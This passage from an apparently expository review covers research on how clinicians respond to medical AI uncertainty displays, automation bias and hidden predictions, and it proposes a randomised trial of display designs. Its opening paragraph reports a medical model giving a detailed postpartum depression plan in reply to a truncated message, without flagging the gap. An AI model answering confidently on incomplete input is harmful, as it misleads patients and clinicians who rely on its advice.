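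Medical AI models failed in similar ways in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which cut off the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would have pointed out the gap or asked a question, but one model wrote a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression. A panel of the author and two clinicians judged 23 of 50 replies inappropriate. Four language models acting as judges each approved between 10 and 16 of those 23. The author's vote makes the panel's count less independent, but the AI judges would have to be much better before a hospital could rely on them alone for this check.

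*When Confidence Fails* and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* focus on confidence, and the latter compares methods of estimating it. The other studies measure accuracy or the choice to answer. Models change quickly, so a hospital should repeat the test on the version it plans to use.

### What clinicians do with uncertainty

Accurate figures help only if they change what clinicians do. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses.

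Some of the 12 acceptances may be due to the uncertainty scores and not to how the experts read them. The researchers chose half of the wrong classifications because their uncertainty scores were low, so the screen gave false reassurance for 15 of the 30 responses. They do not report how many of the 12 acceptances involved low scores.

The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the model uncertain. Their confidence tended to rise when the classification was right and to fall when it was wrong and the score was high. When it was wrong and the score was low, the results were mixed, and in four responses confidence rose because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts. All the experts saw the explanation second, with no comparison group, so a second look at the image alone might have had some of the same effect.

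A larger experiment hid doubtful predictions instead of labelling them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states to make treatment decisions in written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. Clinicians first decided three cases alone, then six with an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead.

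For the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions reversed part of this decline. But clinicians who saw the message instead of a prediction more often failed to give needed treatment than when they worked alone, especially if they had never used AI in practice. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

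Two features of the experiment limit what a hospital can conclude. Everyone decided the cases without AI first, so the comparison with working alone was not randomised. The researchers also chose which predictions to hide by looking up the right answers, which no real tool can do. Still, the result suggests that the message proposed for the woman with the rare illnesses, "The model cannot reliably estimate this patient's risk", might lead a doctor to undertreat her. This is one more reason to follow the message with an instruction to examine her and call a senior colleague.

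Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. Their accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. They switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. For users like these, a prominent warning on every prediction might remove what little benefit the tool has.

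Doctors may not learn a model's weaknesses by working with it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians and a fictitious drug. An AI labelled each of 60 patients as either highly or barely sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug as more effective in the first group (69.5 against 51 out of 100, where 50 was correct). The screen gave no indication of uncertainty. If physicians can't detect a useless label after 60 quick cases with instant results, they are unlikely to detect that a sepsis tool overestimates risk at their hospital.

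None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see the uncertainty of the same prediction. The protocol *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* comes close, with a plan to recruit 420 US physicians and randomly vary, among other things, whether the AI in a written case was more or less certain. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, which appears to report that study, lists aims about the risk of the decision and the amount of information about the AI, but none about certainty. It also measured how physicians rated the tool, not what they decided. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists in Denmark and found that graphs of a model's uncertainty helped them to trust it, but this study did not measure decisions either.

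No study appears to have compared showing separate ranges for missing data and model error with showing a single interval. The closest is the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, which recorded prescribers' preferences and included no case with a missing test.

### A trial that could settle it

A trial could begin with written cases and follow a design much like Jabbour's. Each clinician would decide two cases without a tool, then use a tool for eight more, with two of each kind in this table.

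| Case | Right next step |
|---|---|
| Lactate missing, and the result could change treatment | Send lactate |
| A value missing that could not change treatment | Decide without it |
| Rare illnesses, complete record | Examine, ask a senior colleague, order no repeat tests |
| Rare illnesses and lactate missing | Send lactate and ask a senior colleague |

Researchers would create the gaps by deleting test results from real records, so that they could reveal a result to anyone who ordered the test. The cases in the first and third rows should have the same risk and equally wide combined intervals, so that a clinician who saw only the interval could not tell them apart. About one in ten of the reasons shown on the screen should be wrong, because real software will sometimes give the wrong reason.

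The researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see one of four displays:

- the risk alone
- the risk with one combined interval
- the risk with the reason for doubt, and separate ranges a click away
- the risk with a plain list of missing inputs and no ranges

The main comparison is between the second and third displays. The fourth matters because the message "Lactate not measured" might provide all the benefit, in which case hospitals would not need most of the calculations.

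The main outcome would be the proportion of cases in which the clinician took the right next step. If that proportion is 50% with the single interval and 60% with the separated display, the study needs about 390 independent decisions per display to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar, so, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between them, each display needs a little over 80 clinicians, or about 330 in all.

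The researchers should also record treatment decisions and the time each one took. They could score the decisions by the department's own threshold, counting a missed case of sepsis as equal to four unnecessary treatments. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared the quality of clinicians' decisions with the quality that would have resulted from always following the AI. The researchers could add this comparison to show whether clinicians improved on the AI's advice.

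The answer form needs more options than "treat", "test" and "wait". In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians deciding on sepsis treatment often gave a little fluid to see how the patient responded, instead of saying they were unsure. A form without that option would not record a common way of dealing with doubt.

Written cases can't show what happens after a display has been on the ward for three months. The next stage should randomise wards or weeks rather than patients, because a doctor who has learned from one patient's screen to look for missing lactates will do it for the next patient too. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review about ear infections, recommends the reporting guidelines DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluations and CONSORT-AI for the trials that follow. It also warns that a tool can bring clinicians closer to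 the right diagnosis and still increase unnecessary examinations.

Needless tests are therefore the first failure to watch for. Staff should count the tests ordered for patients whose treatment no result could have changed, and the repeat tests for patients like the woman with the rare illnesses. If both counts rise, clinicians may be ordering blood tests when they see "uncertain" without reading the reason.

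The opposite failure is that clinicians ignore the messages. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that when uncertainty information is too complex or fits poorly into their workflow, clinicians may disregard it and treat the output as simply right or wrong. The hospital could track the share of missing-test messages that lead to a test within an hour. A steady fall over the first few weeks would be a reason to show fewer messages.

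Three other signs concern patients' safety. Doctors might delay antibiotics for someone already in shock while they wait for the lactate result. Patients whose screen shows no risk might receive less treatment than similar patients did before, as in Jabbour's experiment. And doctors might stop looking for gaps themselves, and so order fewer tests when the software fails to name a missing one. The trial can detect that last effect only if, in some of its cases, an important value is missing and the display doesn't mention it.
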